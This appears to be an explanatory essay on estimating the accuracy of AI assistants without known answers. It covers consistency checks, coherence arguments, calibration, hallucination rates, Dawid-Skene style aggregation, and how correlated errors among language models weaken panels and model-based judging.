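When the answers contradict each other, the patient knows that at least one is wrong, without having to assume the answers are independent. For example, an assistant might say yes when asked whether ibuprofen is safe with the drug, and yes again when asked whether the combination is dangerous.

Suppose the patient asks 100 yes-or-no questions in two wordings each, and the assistant contradicts itself on 12 of them. Each contradiction contains exactly one wrong answer, so at least 12 of the 200 answers are wrong, an error rate of 6%. In general, if the assistant contradicts itself on a share d of the questions and is wrong both times on a share f, then

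average error = d/2 + f

The patient can observe d but not f, which could be anything from zero to 1 − d, so twelve contradictions could mean any error rate from 6% to 94%. If the assistant never contradicts itself, its error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Open questions can give a stronger result. If a patient asks five times for the maximum daily dose and gets five different numbers, at least four of them are wrong.

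Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general method for judging models on questions that people can't answer. They look for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. For instance, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A model that breaks such a rule has made at least one mistake, though the check doesn't show which answer is wrong.

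The researchers tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board should not change the evaluation. But when they did this to 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluation, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, shifted by more than 0.05 in 20% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before deciding reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A deliberate search for failures, which generated new positions from the worst ones found so far, found up to nine times as many as testing random positions.

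The language models of the time did worse. GPT-4 forecast that sporting records would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible, and GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's history. Fluri and colleagues regard such flaws as a major barrier to trusting models with critical decisions. Their chess result suggests a more moderate conclusion. Leela is certainly wrong about some positions, but a player who stopped consulting it for that reason would lose more games. A contradiction shows that one of two answers is wrong, but it gives the patient little evidence about whether another adviser would do better.

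### Can consistency predict accuracy?

Consistency might still be a useful sign of accuracy, even if it doesn't guarantee it. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this on predictions about real events. They chose events whose outcomes were already known but too recent for the models to have seen in training, so they could compare each model's consistency with its accuracy.

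The researchers scored inconsistency by how much money a gambler could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, and will trade at those odds. A gambler can sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans win. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The researchers' version penalizes errors more heavily when probabilities are near 0 or 100%. Giving an event 50% and its opposite 60% scores about 0.01, while giving them 89% and 1% scores nearly six times as much, even though both totals are ten points away from 100%.

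Forecasters with better consistency scores also tended to be more accurate. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for the check based on the rule that connects the probability of two events happening together to the probability of one given the other, but some other checks were poor predictors of accuracy.

Part of the reason may be that some checks are easy to pass. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten rules in the study, including the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. The same forecaster fails the rule about conditional probabilities, because a 50% chance of one event and a 50% chance of a second given the first imply a 25% chance of both, not 50%.

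Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers until they were consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used to adjust them, but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate. Apparently, whatever made the good forecasters accurate also made them consistent, and forcing a forecaster to be consistent did not give it the knowledge it lacked. An AI company that trained its assistant to avoid contradictions could therefore make contradictions a weaker sign of inaccuracy.

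Results that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in November 2026 give another reason for caution. The firm tested "decision models", which choose between fixed options and attach a probability to each. It took 120 questions and reordered the options, swapped their labels or negated the question. Mammoth 27B kept to the same answer on 99% of the questions, compared with 91% for Drex Max v1.1 and 67% for Clef. But Mammoth scored so well largely because it often chose not to answer, however the question was put, so a model can be very consistent and still give a patient little help.

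### Witnesses who tell the same story

Philosophers have a parallel debate about whether coherence, or how well a set of claims fits together, is a reason to think the claims true. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), C. I. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. He argued that their agreement can make the story highly probable, even though none of them deserves much belief alone.

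The calculation supports Lewis. Suppose one of 100 people committed a burglary, and each witness names the right person only 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. After one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith did it is 30%. It rises to 95% after a second witness independently names Smith and to 99.9% after a third, because mistaken witnesses would rarely name the same person.

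But agreement adds nothing if the witnesses know nothing. If each of them picks a name at random from all 100, the probability stays at 1% even when ten of them all name Smith. A detective who thinks ten matching names can't be a coincidence never fully believed the witnesses were guessing. Olsson's *Against Coherence* (2005) argues that coherence can't create credibility from nothing, contrary to what some philosophers had hoped, and that witnesses need both some credibility of their own and a good deal of independence.

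Bovens and Hartmann found that the more coherent of two stories is not always the more probable, whatever measure of coherence is used, even if the stories are equally likely beforehand and equally reliable independent sources vouch for them. Olsson proved a similar result.

Suppose two stories contain three claims each, and each story has a 5% chance of being entirely true. In story A, there is a 30% chance that exactly one claim is false, a 10% chance that exactly two are, and a 55% chance that all three are. In story B, those chances are 20%, 70% and 5%. Story A is more coherent, because there is a 60% chance that its claims are all true or all false, compared with 10% for story B. Now suppose a separate source confirms each claim.

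| Accuracy of the sources | Probability that story A is true | Probability that story B is true |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11% | 10% |
| 80% | 36% | 35% |
| 95% | 76% | 80% |

The more coherent story is ahead when the sources are poor but behind when they are good. With accurate sources, the main danger is that a single false claim has slipped through, and story A is more exposed to that. Ranking the stories by how well they hang together therefore requires knowing how accurate the sources are, which is what the patient is trying to find out. Collins and colleagues mention another counter-intuitive result, also due to Bovens and Hartmann, that evidence from independent sources is not always more compelling.

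Agreement among a single assistant's answers is weaker evidence than agreement among Lewis's witnesses, because the answers all come from the same source. If the assistant confuses the patient's drug with another that has a similar name, it may describe a dose, side effects and foods to avoid that all fit together because they are all true of the wrong drug. Agreement between advisers with different information is closer to what Lewis had in mind.

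### Looking for truth inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for consistency there instead of in its answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues gave a model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". Without using any correct answers, they trained a simple probe, a formula that turns the model's internal activity into a probability that the answer is right. The probabilities for the two versions only had to add up to about 100%, as they would for a statement and its negation, and not both be near 50%. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

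The method has the same label-switching problem, since a probe that detects falsehood meets both conditions as well as one that detects truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in 2023 that a probe can also meet the conditions perfectly while ignoring the truth. It can do this using any property that some questions have and others lack, such as mentioning a drug. If the probe assigns 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version of every question with the property, and does the reverse for the rest, its two probabilities always add up to one and it is never undecided. In their experiments, when the researchers added the opinion of a fictional character called Alice to each text, the probes often learned to detect what Alice thought.

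A later method requires much more consistency. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues had a model search for a set of true-or-false labels in which each label was easy to predict from the others and no two contradicted each other. They then trained the model on those labels. On tests of mathematical reasoning and common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers.

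That suggests that on many ordinary subjects the truth is the pattern a language model can predict most easily. But the method recovers only patterns that the model can already predict easily. When the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance. A widely believed falsehood might also be easier for a model to predict than an obscure truth, and the researchers could rule this out on their tests only because they had the answers. The patient has neither the answers nor access to the inside of the model.

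### Stated confidence

The patient can, however, ask the assistant how sure it is. But the patient can't tell how reliable that answer is, any more than the advice itself, until somebody has compared many such answers with the truth.

The comparison has to cover both calibration and discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An assistant that said it was 80% sure of every answer, and was right 80% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help the patient decide which answers to check.

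A model whose confidence separates good answers from bad can make up for being less accurate. For its decision models, Artificial Analysis uses a score of

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

where p is the probability the model gives its chosen answer, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer always scores at least 50 and a wrong one at most 50, but a confident mistake scores close to zero. In one of its tests, a model had to answer 15 questions about a document and passed only if all 15 answers were right. Clef passed 36% of the documents and Celeris-1.1 only 24%, yet the two had the same overall score, because Clef's confidence was much further from the results. The average squared gap between confidence and outcome was 0.27 for Clef and 0.15 for Celeris. Someone who could pass doubtful documents to a colleague might do equally well with either.

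Confidence in single answers can mislead someone who relies on several at once. In the same test, Drex Max v1.1 got 97% of its individual answers right, but it got all 15 right on only 63% of the documents.

### How often assistants guess

An assistant can also admit that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models do so on factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that the model gives a wrong answer in half of the cases where it fails to give the right one, not that half of all its answers are wrong.

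The rate varies widely between leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* put it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one other model answered more questions correctly. Rates can also fall quickly. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy.

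For someone who can't check a model's answers, the most useful figure is the share of the answers it gives that are right. This share can be roughly calculated for three of the models from their published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
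| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered the most questions correctly, but a definite answer from it was less likely to be correct than one from either Gemini model. A lawyer who will look everything up anyway might still prefer it, while the patient with the blood-pressure drug might do better with a model that more often declines to answer when it would otherwise be guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) compared models' guessing with their overall scores and found that general ability is a poor guide to how often a model guesses.

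These percentages would be too pessimistic for everyday questions, because the test measures what a model can recall and its makers have removed the questions that had become too easy. The patient also can't work out a guessing rate at home, because an assistant that never declines a question may be guessing constantly or may know all the answers.

People tend to overestimate an assistant's confidence in its answers. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these judgments with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it had assigned to each answer. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and their judgments separated right answers from wrong ones less well than its internal confidence did.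 Longer explanations made people more confident, but the answers were no more accurate.

When the researchers rewrote the explanations to express doubt whenever the AI's internal confidence was low, people's judgments improved on both counts. The phrase "I'm not sure" became useful because the researchers had tied it to a number that tracked whether the AI was right. They knew the number did this because they had the correct answers.

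## How can several advisers' accuracies be estimated without an answer key?

Asking one assistant the same question three times doesn't help when it makes the same mistake each time. A different assistant may not have learned the same wrong fact. Suppose the patient therefore asks three assistants, A, B and C, each yes-or-no question, and still never sees a correct answer. The patient can estimate each assistant's accuracy from how often they agree, as long as their errors are conditionally independent. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that this condition may nearly hold for advisers who have not communicated, or who use independent sources of information. Assistants trained on much of the same text may well violate it, but the method is easiest to understand if we first assume that the condition holds.

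### Counting knowns and unknowns

Each adviser adds two unknowns, its sensitivity and its specificity, and the base rate adds one more, so n advisers give 2n + 1 unknowns. The patient can count how often each pattern of answers occurs. Three advisers can produce eight patterns on a yes-or-no question, and because the eight frequencies add up to 100%, only seven are independent. In general, n advisers give 2ⁿ − 1 independent frequencies, a number that grows much faster than 2n + 1. Walter and Irwig (1988) compared the two counts in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*.

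| Advisers | Unknowns | Independent observed shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

It takes at least three advisers to have as many observations as unknowns, and Walter and Irwig show that three is still the minimum when there are more than two possible answers. With four or more, the extra observations can be used to test whether the model fits. But having as many observations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a solution, because some of the observations may carry no information.

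### From agreement to accuracy

The calculation is simplest when half of the true answers are yes and each assistant is as accurate on questions whose true answer is yes as on those whose true answer is no. Every assistant then answers yes half of the time, however accurate it is, so the patient can estimate accuracy only from how often the assistants agree with each other.

Two assistants agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are aᵢ and aⱼ,

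agreement = aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ)

It helps to measure accuracy on a different scale, b = 2a − 1, which is 1 for a perfect adviser, 0 for a coin and −1 for one that is always wrong. The equation then becomes

agreement = (1 + bᵢbⱼ)/2

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives the three products:

b_A × b_B = 0.48

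b_A × b_C = 0.32

b_B × b_C = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives b_A² = 0.64, so b_A is 0.8 and A is 90% accurate. Then b_B is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and b_C is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, so B is 80% accurate and C is 70% accurate.

But b_A could also be −0.8, which has the same square. The other two would then be negative too, and the accuracies would be 10%, 20% and 30%. This is the label-switching problem again, and adding advisers doesn't remove it. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, resolve it by assuming that most of the advisers do better than chance.

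The patient can still catch one bad assistant by assuming that most of the three are right more often than wrong. If C were right only 30% of the time, it would agree with A on 34% of the questions and with B on 38%. Either A and B are good and C is usually wrong, or C is decent and the other two are nearly always wrong. Under the assumption, the patient would choose the first explanation, which would be a mistake if two of the three assistants were usually wrong.

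A different problem arises if C guesses at random between two answers, because it then agrees with A and with B half of the time, whatever their accuracies. The only useful observation left is how often A and B agree, and that one number is not enough to determine both of their accuracies.

An adviser that is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip makes the estimates unstable, because the formula divides by a product close to zero. Even in the example above, if B and C happened to agree on 57 of 100 questions instead of 62, the formula would put A's accuracy at 102%. The typical error in A's estimate would be about eight percentage points after 100 questions and under one point after 10,000. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) proves an upper bound on the error of such three-way estimates. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, but becomes 32 times as large when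 the weakest adviser's b is halved.

The true answers to real questions are seldom split evenly between yes and no, and an adviser's sensitivity may differ from its specificity. Jaffe and colleagues therefore replace the agreement rates with covariances, which measure how far two advisers' answers move together beyond what their separate yes-rates would produce. The pairwise covariances do not determine the base rate, so the method also uses a similar measure for three advisers at once. This three-way measure is zero when half of the true answers are yes, and its size relative to the pairwise covariances shows how uneven the split is. With enough questions, the yes-rates, the pairwise covariances and the three-way measure together determine all seven unknowns, apart from the choice of sign.

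### Guess, score, re-weight, repeat

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already given a more general method, which is still the standard one. They wanted to estimate how often doctors make errors when recording facts about patients, without knowing the true facts. One of their examples had five anaesthetists rating the same patients' fitness for surgery. The method works as follows:

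1. Guess the true answer to each question, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as an answer key and work out each adviser's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to calculate how probable each possible answer is, giving more weight to the more accurate advisers.
4. Work out the error rates again from these probabilities, so that a question with a 70% chance of a yes counts as 0.7 of a yes and 0.3 of a no.
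5. Repeat the last two steps until the figures stop changing.

In the example with three assistants, all three would agree on 51 of a typical set of 100 questions. A would disagree with the other two on 11, B on 15 and C on 23. The table shows how the estimates change if the patient again assumes that half of the true answers are yes and that each assistant is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no.

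| Estimated accuracy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against the majority vote | 89% | 85% | 77% |
| After one re-weighting | 88% | 82% | 72% |
| After four | 88% | 81% | 70% |
| In the end | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Scoring against the majority vote overestimates the accuracy of B and C because their own votes help decide the answers they are scored against. It underestimates A's accuracy because it marks A wrong on all 11 questions where no other adviser agrees with A, although A would be right on about five of them. Dawid and Skene's re-weighting procedure, which they called "slow but sure", corrects both errors but takes many rounds.

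In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe the best way to combine the answers once the accuracies are known. If the advisers' errors are independent, each vote on a balanced yes-or-no question should have a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)), the logarithm of the odds that the adviser is right. Here the weights are 2.20 for A, 1.39 for B and 0.85 for C, so B and C together only just outvote A. The combined answers would be right 90.2% of the time, against 90% for A alone, so the patient gains almost nothing by combining them but a great deal by learning that A is the most accurate adviser.

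Walter and Irwig applied the same model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers had independently looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had it, and that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of those cases. Scoring the readers against their majority verdict would have given miss rates of only 15%, 25% and 16%. But the model's miss rates were uncertain by 11 to 17 points either way, because only about 90 of the men had the condition. The second reader looks the least accurate, though Walter and Irwig point out that the same figures could arise if the first and third readers tended to make the same mistakes.

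The method's main technical weakness is that it stops improving on its first guess once no small change makes the answers more probable. It may therefore settle on a local optimum, a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. In the example, if the patient starts by assuming that every assistant is 50% accurate, the estimates never change. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, found a better starting point. They divide the advisers into three groups, apply a three-way calculation to the groups' average answers, and start the repeated scoring from the result. They prove that even one round is then enough to come close to the best possible accuracy. They also make a weaker assumption about chance. Within each group, the right answer must on average be more common than any particular wrong one, but there is no limit on how inaccurate an individual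 adviser can be.

The method also needs a lot of data when there are many possible answers. With four grades of fitness for surgery, it had to estimate 60 separate error rates for the five anaesthetists. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, tested the effect of scarce data using five AI models that graded news summaries. With 1,600 summaries, Dawid and Skene's method matched human ratings better than a plain average of the grades did, with a rank correlation of 0.555 against 0.521. With only 50 summaries, it did only slightly better than the average (0.529 against 0.526), while a statistical model with far fewer unknowns per grader still reached 0.550. But that model assumes that every grader tends to give better texts higher grades, so it can't detect one that does the opposite.

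### Two advisers and two sets of questions

Two advisers are enough if they answer two sets of questions with different base rates. Hui and Walter proved this for medical tests in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980). Each set provides three independent shares, six in all. If each test's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, there are also six unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two base rates).

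One study compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer tine test, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. In the school district, 528 people tested negative on both, so infection was evidently rare and many of the few positive results were probably false alarms. In the sanatorium, 887 people tested positive on both, so a negative result was more likely to be a missed case than in the school district. The study's model estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second had the disease.

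| | Mantoux | Tine |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of healthy people who test positive | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Estimated share of infected people who test negative | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Share of 362 proven cases who tested negative | 3.0% | 3.3% |

The last row comes from patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, and it agrees well with the estimates. But these patients came from the same study as the sanatorium group, so the comparison provides little evidence about how the tests performed in the school district. The mirror-image solution also still fits the data, so Hui and Walter exclude it by assuming that the established test is better than chance.

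The method requires each assistant to be as accurate on one set of questions as on the other. A patient with two assistants might use one set about common side effects, where most true answers are yes, and another about rare ones, where most are no, but an assistant that knows the common side effects well may be guessing about the rare ones. Rewording the first set so that yes becomes no doesn't create a second set, because consistent assistants would swap their answers and give the patient no new information.

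### Web sources and human crowds

Computer scientists developed similar methods, known as truth discovery or fact-finding, for websites and social media posts. *On Bayesian Interpretation of Fact-finding in Information Networks* (Wang, Abdelzaher and colleagues) describes the basic version, which scores each claim by the credibility of the sources that make it, then scores each source by the credibility of its claims, and repeats both steps until the scores settle. Unlike the patient's assistants, the sources choose what to talk about, and the method doesn't treat a source's silence as evidence against a claim.

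The scores rank the sources but don't show how often each one is right, so Wang and colleagues worked out how to convert the scores into probabilities. In simulations with more than 40 sources and 2,000 claims, half of them true, their method misjudged less than 1% of the claims. The simulated sources made independent errors and were all at least as good as chance, so this result shows how well the method works when its assumptions hold.

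Consistency checks can expose a single model's mistakes, and they also help to judge a group of models. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) estimated the accuracy of programs that sort items into categories. They used the agreement among the programs, together with rules such as "nothing can belong to both of these categories". On four real data sets, the estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracies.

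Agreement between people is also evidence of how accurate they are. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025), 376 people judged how likely each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims was to be true. The average participant was right about 62% of the time, and a majority vote of ten or more people approached 70%. A model that inferred each person's accuracy and overconfidence from the judgments alone did better, and about as well as a method that corrected each person's judgments using claims with known answers.

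### A jury of small language models

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test with AI advisers. It gave nine language models 1,560 questions on general knowledge, science, common sense and school mathematics. The models were tiny by current standards, and their accuracies ranged from 24% to 75%. The researchers sampled eight answers per question from each model and used a simple version of Dawid and Skene's method, with a single accuracy for each model. They estimated these accuracies from half of the questions, without the correct answers, and tested the resulting weights on the other half.

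| Method | Uses correct answers? | Questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, one answer per model | No | 63.0% |
| All eight samples, equal weights | No | 71.4% |
| Best single model | Yes, to find out which it is | 75.0% |
| All eight samples, weights from known answers | Yes | 76.2% |
| All eight samples, weights from agreement | No | 76.9% |

Weights fitted using known answers had no detectable advantage over weights based on agreement. The agreement-based weights did slightly better, but this could easily be chance, since the difference was within the noise once the researchers allowed for how much both sets of weights depended on the questions used to fit them. A plain vote did much worse than the best model because it weighted the weakest models as heavily as the strongest.

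The two-point gain over the best single model came mostly from the 120 mathematics questions, on which the weighted group scored 20 points higher. The best model overall was mediocre at mathematics, and another model in the group was good at it. On the 1,200 questions about science and common sense, the group did no better than its best member. A patient with one clearly superior assistant can therefore expect little benefit from adding weaker ones, unless they can answer questions that it can't.

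A group's combined answers can be good even when the estimates of its members' accuracy are poor. Rozza and colleagues also tested one of Ai and colleagues' methods, which infers accuracy from pairwise agreement, much as the three-way formula does. It ranked the nine models almost perfectly but overestimated the accuracy of every one, by 14 points on average. The group's own confidence was even further off, averaging 99% for answers that were right 77% of the time.

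### What more answer options add

With yes-or-no questions, two advisers that are always wrong agree every time, just as two that are always right do. With four options, two advisers that are always wrong agree only a third of the time if their wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options. Rozza and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the answers can reveal the advisers' accuracies even if all of them are worse than chance. The advisers' errors must still be independent, and at least three advisers must differ from pure guessing.

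The proof again uses a new scale. For an adviser with accuracy a on questions with K options, let

s = (Ka − 1)/(K − 1)

This value is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Pairwise agreement depends only on products of two such values, so reversing every sign leaves it unchanged. Three-way agreement also depends on the product of three values, multiplied by K − 2, where K is the number of answer options. Reversing every sign changes the sign of that product, so three-way agreement can determine the overall sign when there are three or more options. With two options, K − 2 is zero and the sign remains unknown.

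If three advisers are each right 10% of the time on four-option questions, each pair agrees on 28% of the questions. The same is true if they are each right 40% of the time. But all three give the same answer on 8.2% of the questions in the first case and 8.8% in the second. Telling the two cases apart reliably from such a small difference would take thousands of questions.

The proof doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find the right solution either. When Rozza and colleagues used one answer per model, the procedure could settle on either of two solutions. One rated the strongest models as nearly always wrong, and following it would have given the right answer only about 9% of the time. Yet it fitted the observed answers better than the sensible solution did on all ten random splits of the questions. The procedure always reached this bad solution when it started by assuming that every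 model was 30% accurate, and never did when it started at 60%. The researchers had removed from their proof the assumption that advisers beat chance, but they still relied on something like it when choosing where to start.

Even the assumption that wrong answers are spread evenly is a strong one, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If most advisers choose the same wrong answer, it will look correct. Rozza and colleagues checked the models against the correct answers and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. This was as true of models from different families as of related ones. They then extended their method to allow for a "lure", a wrong answer that attracts several models at once. The extension slightly lowered accuracy, from 76.9% to 76.4%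 when it treated all nine models as susceptible to the same lure, and to 76.2% when it gave each family its own.

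## What happens when advisers share the same mistakes?

Suppose the patient asks three assistants a long list of yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Two of the assistants are 70% accurate and agree on every question because they run on the same model. The third is 90% accurate and makes its mistakes independently, so it agrees with each of the other two on 66% of the questions (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1).

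To estimate accuracy from agreement, the three-way formula converts these rates into products of 1, 0.32 and 0.32. For each twin, b² = 1 × 0.32/0.32 = 1, an estimated accuracy of 100%. For the third assistant, b² = 0.32 × 0.32/1, so b = 0.32 and the estimated accuracy is 66%, the same as its rate of agreement with the twins. A patient who weighted the votes by these estimates would always follow the twins and be right on 70% of the questions, instead of the 90% they would get right by following the third assistant.

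Much less overlap can cause the same problem. Two assistants that are each 70% accurate will both be wrong on 9% of the questions if their mistakes are independent. If they are both wrong on 13% instead, the formula gives all three assistants an estimated accuracy of 78%. At 20%, it gives the two weak ones 89% and the best one 71%.

A fourth, independent assistant would show the patient that something was wrong, because no four accuracies would fit all six rates of agreement. But the patient still couldn't tell whether the twins share mistakes or are always right while the other two share mistakes, because both explanations fit the answers equally well. Any set of answers is consistent with any one of the assistants being perfect, as long as the others can err together. To choose between these explanations, the patient needs information from outside the answers, such as the fact that two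 of the assistants run on the same model.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option. This excludes agreement on right answers, which any two good models will show. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

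Models overlapped more in their errors when they came from the same company, shared an architecture, or were more accurate. On Helm, coming from the same company added about two percentage points to a pair's overlap, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about five. Some high overlaps would have been hard to predict. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

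The 33% baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If one of them attracts 80% of the mistaken answers and the other two attract 10% each, two unrelated models will match 66% of the time when both are wrong. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. The cause makes no difference to the patient, because shared mistakes distort the agreement-based estimates either way.

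In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how often models make the same mistakes, correcting for how tempting the wrong answers were. They put questions from ten benchmarks to 38 models, five times each. For each pair of models, they looked at every pairing of answers in which at least one was wrong, and counted how often both were wrong in the same way. They then estimated how often this would happen by chance, using the other 36 models to gauge how tempting each question's wrong answers were. On the resulting scale, 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap.

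They also used a file-compression program to measure how similar each pair's writing was on unrelated, open-ended prompts, since texts with shared patterns compress better together than apart. The average error overlap was 0.17 for pairs with the most similar writing and 0.09 for pairs with the least similar, so even models that wrote very differently shared more errors than chance would produce. But how similar the models' answers were in meaning had almost no relation to error overlap. Two assistants that seem to have different opinions may still make the same factual mistakes.

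The overlap also seems to grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions should agree about 65% of the time, so a pair that agreed on 80% would score 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

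Shared mistakes also make it risky to have one assistant check another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate than the smaller Qwen on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for those models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues point to the likely reason, which is that a judge will pass a wrong answer it would have given itself and fail a right answer it doesn't know.

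### How many opinions is a panel worth?

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out why adding more voters stops helping. Suppose each of N advisers is right with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two advisers' results (1 if each is right on exactly the same questions as the other, 0 if their successes are unrelated). The share of advisers who are right then has a variance of

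p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Suppose N advisers' errors have the same variance, and the errors of any two advisers have the same positive correlation ρ. Averaging their answers then reduces error variance only as much as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent advisers would, which is never more than 1/ρ however large the panel is.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this correlation for six leading models that had to pick the better of two answers. The average was 0.44, which makes the six equivalent to 6/(1 + 5 × 0.44), or about 1.9 independent judges. Even a thousand such models would be equivalent to only 2.3. Coming from the same company made little difference, since the correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result in its title.

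Mixing different kinds of model helps more than mixing brands. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of a leading model and an open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found that, in two political text classification tasks, generative models' errors overlapped about 2.2 times as much with one another as with RoBERTa's, an older type of model. But a model's errors can be independent because the model is less accurate, and the panels with the most independent evidence did not always have the most accurate majority vote.

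Numerical estimates have the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough estimates of unknown quantities. When copies of one model answered the same question, their random deviations were unrelated, so averaging would remove them. But different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.65 on the measures least affected by extreme values. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others.

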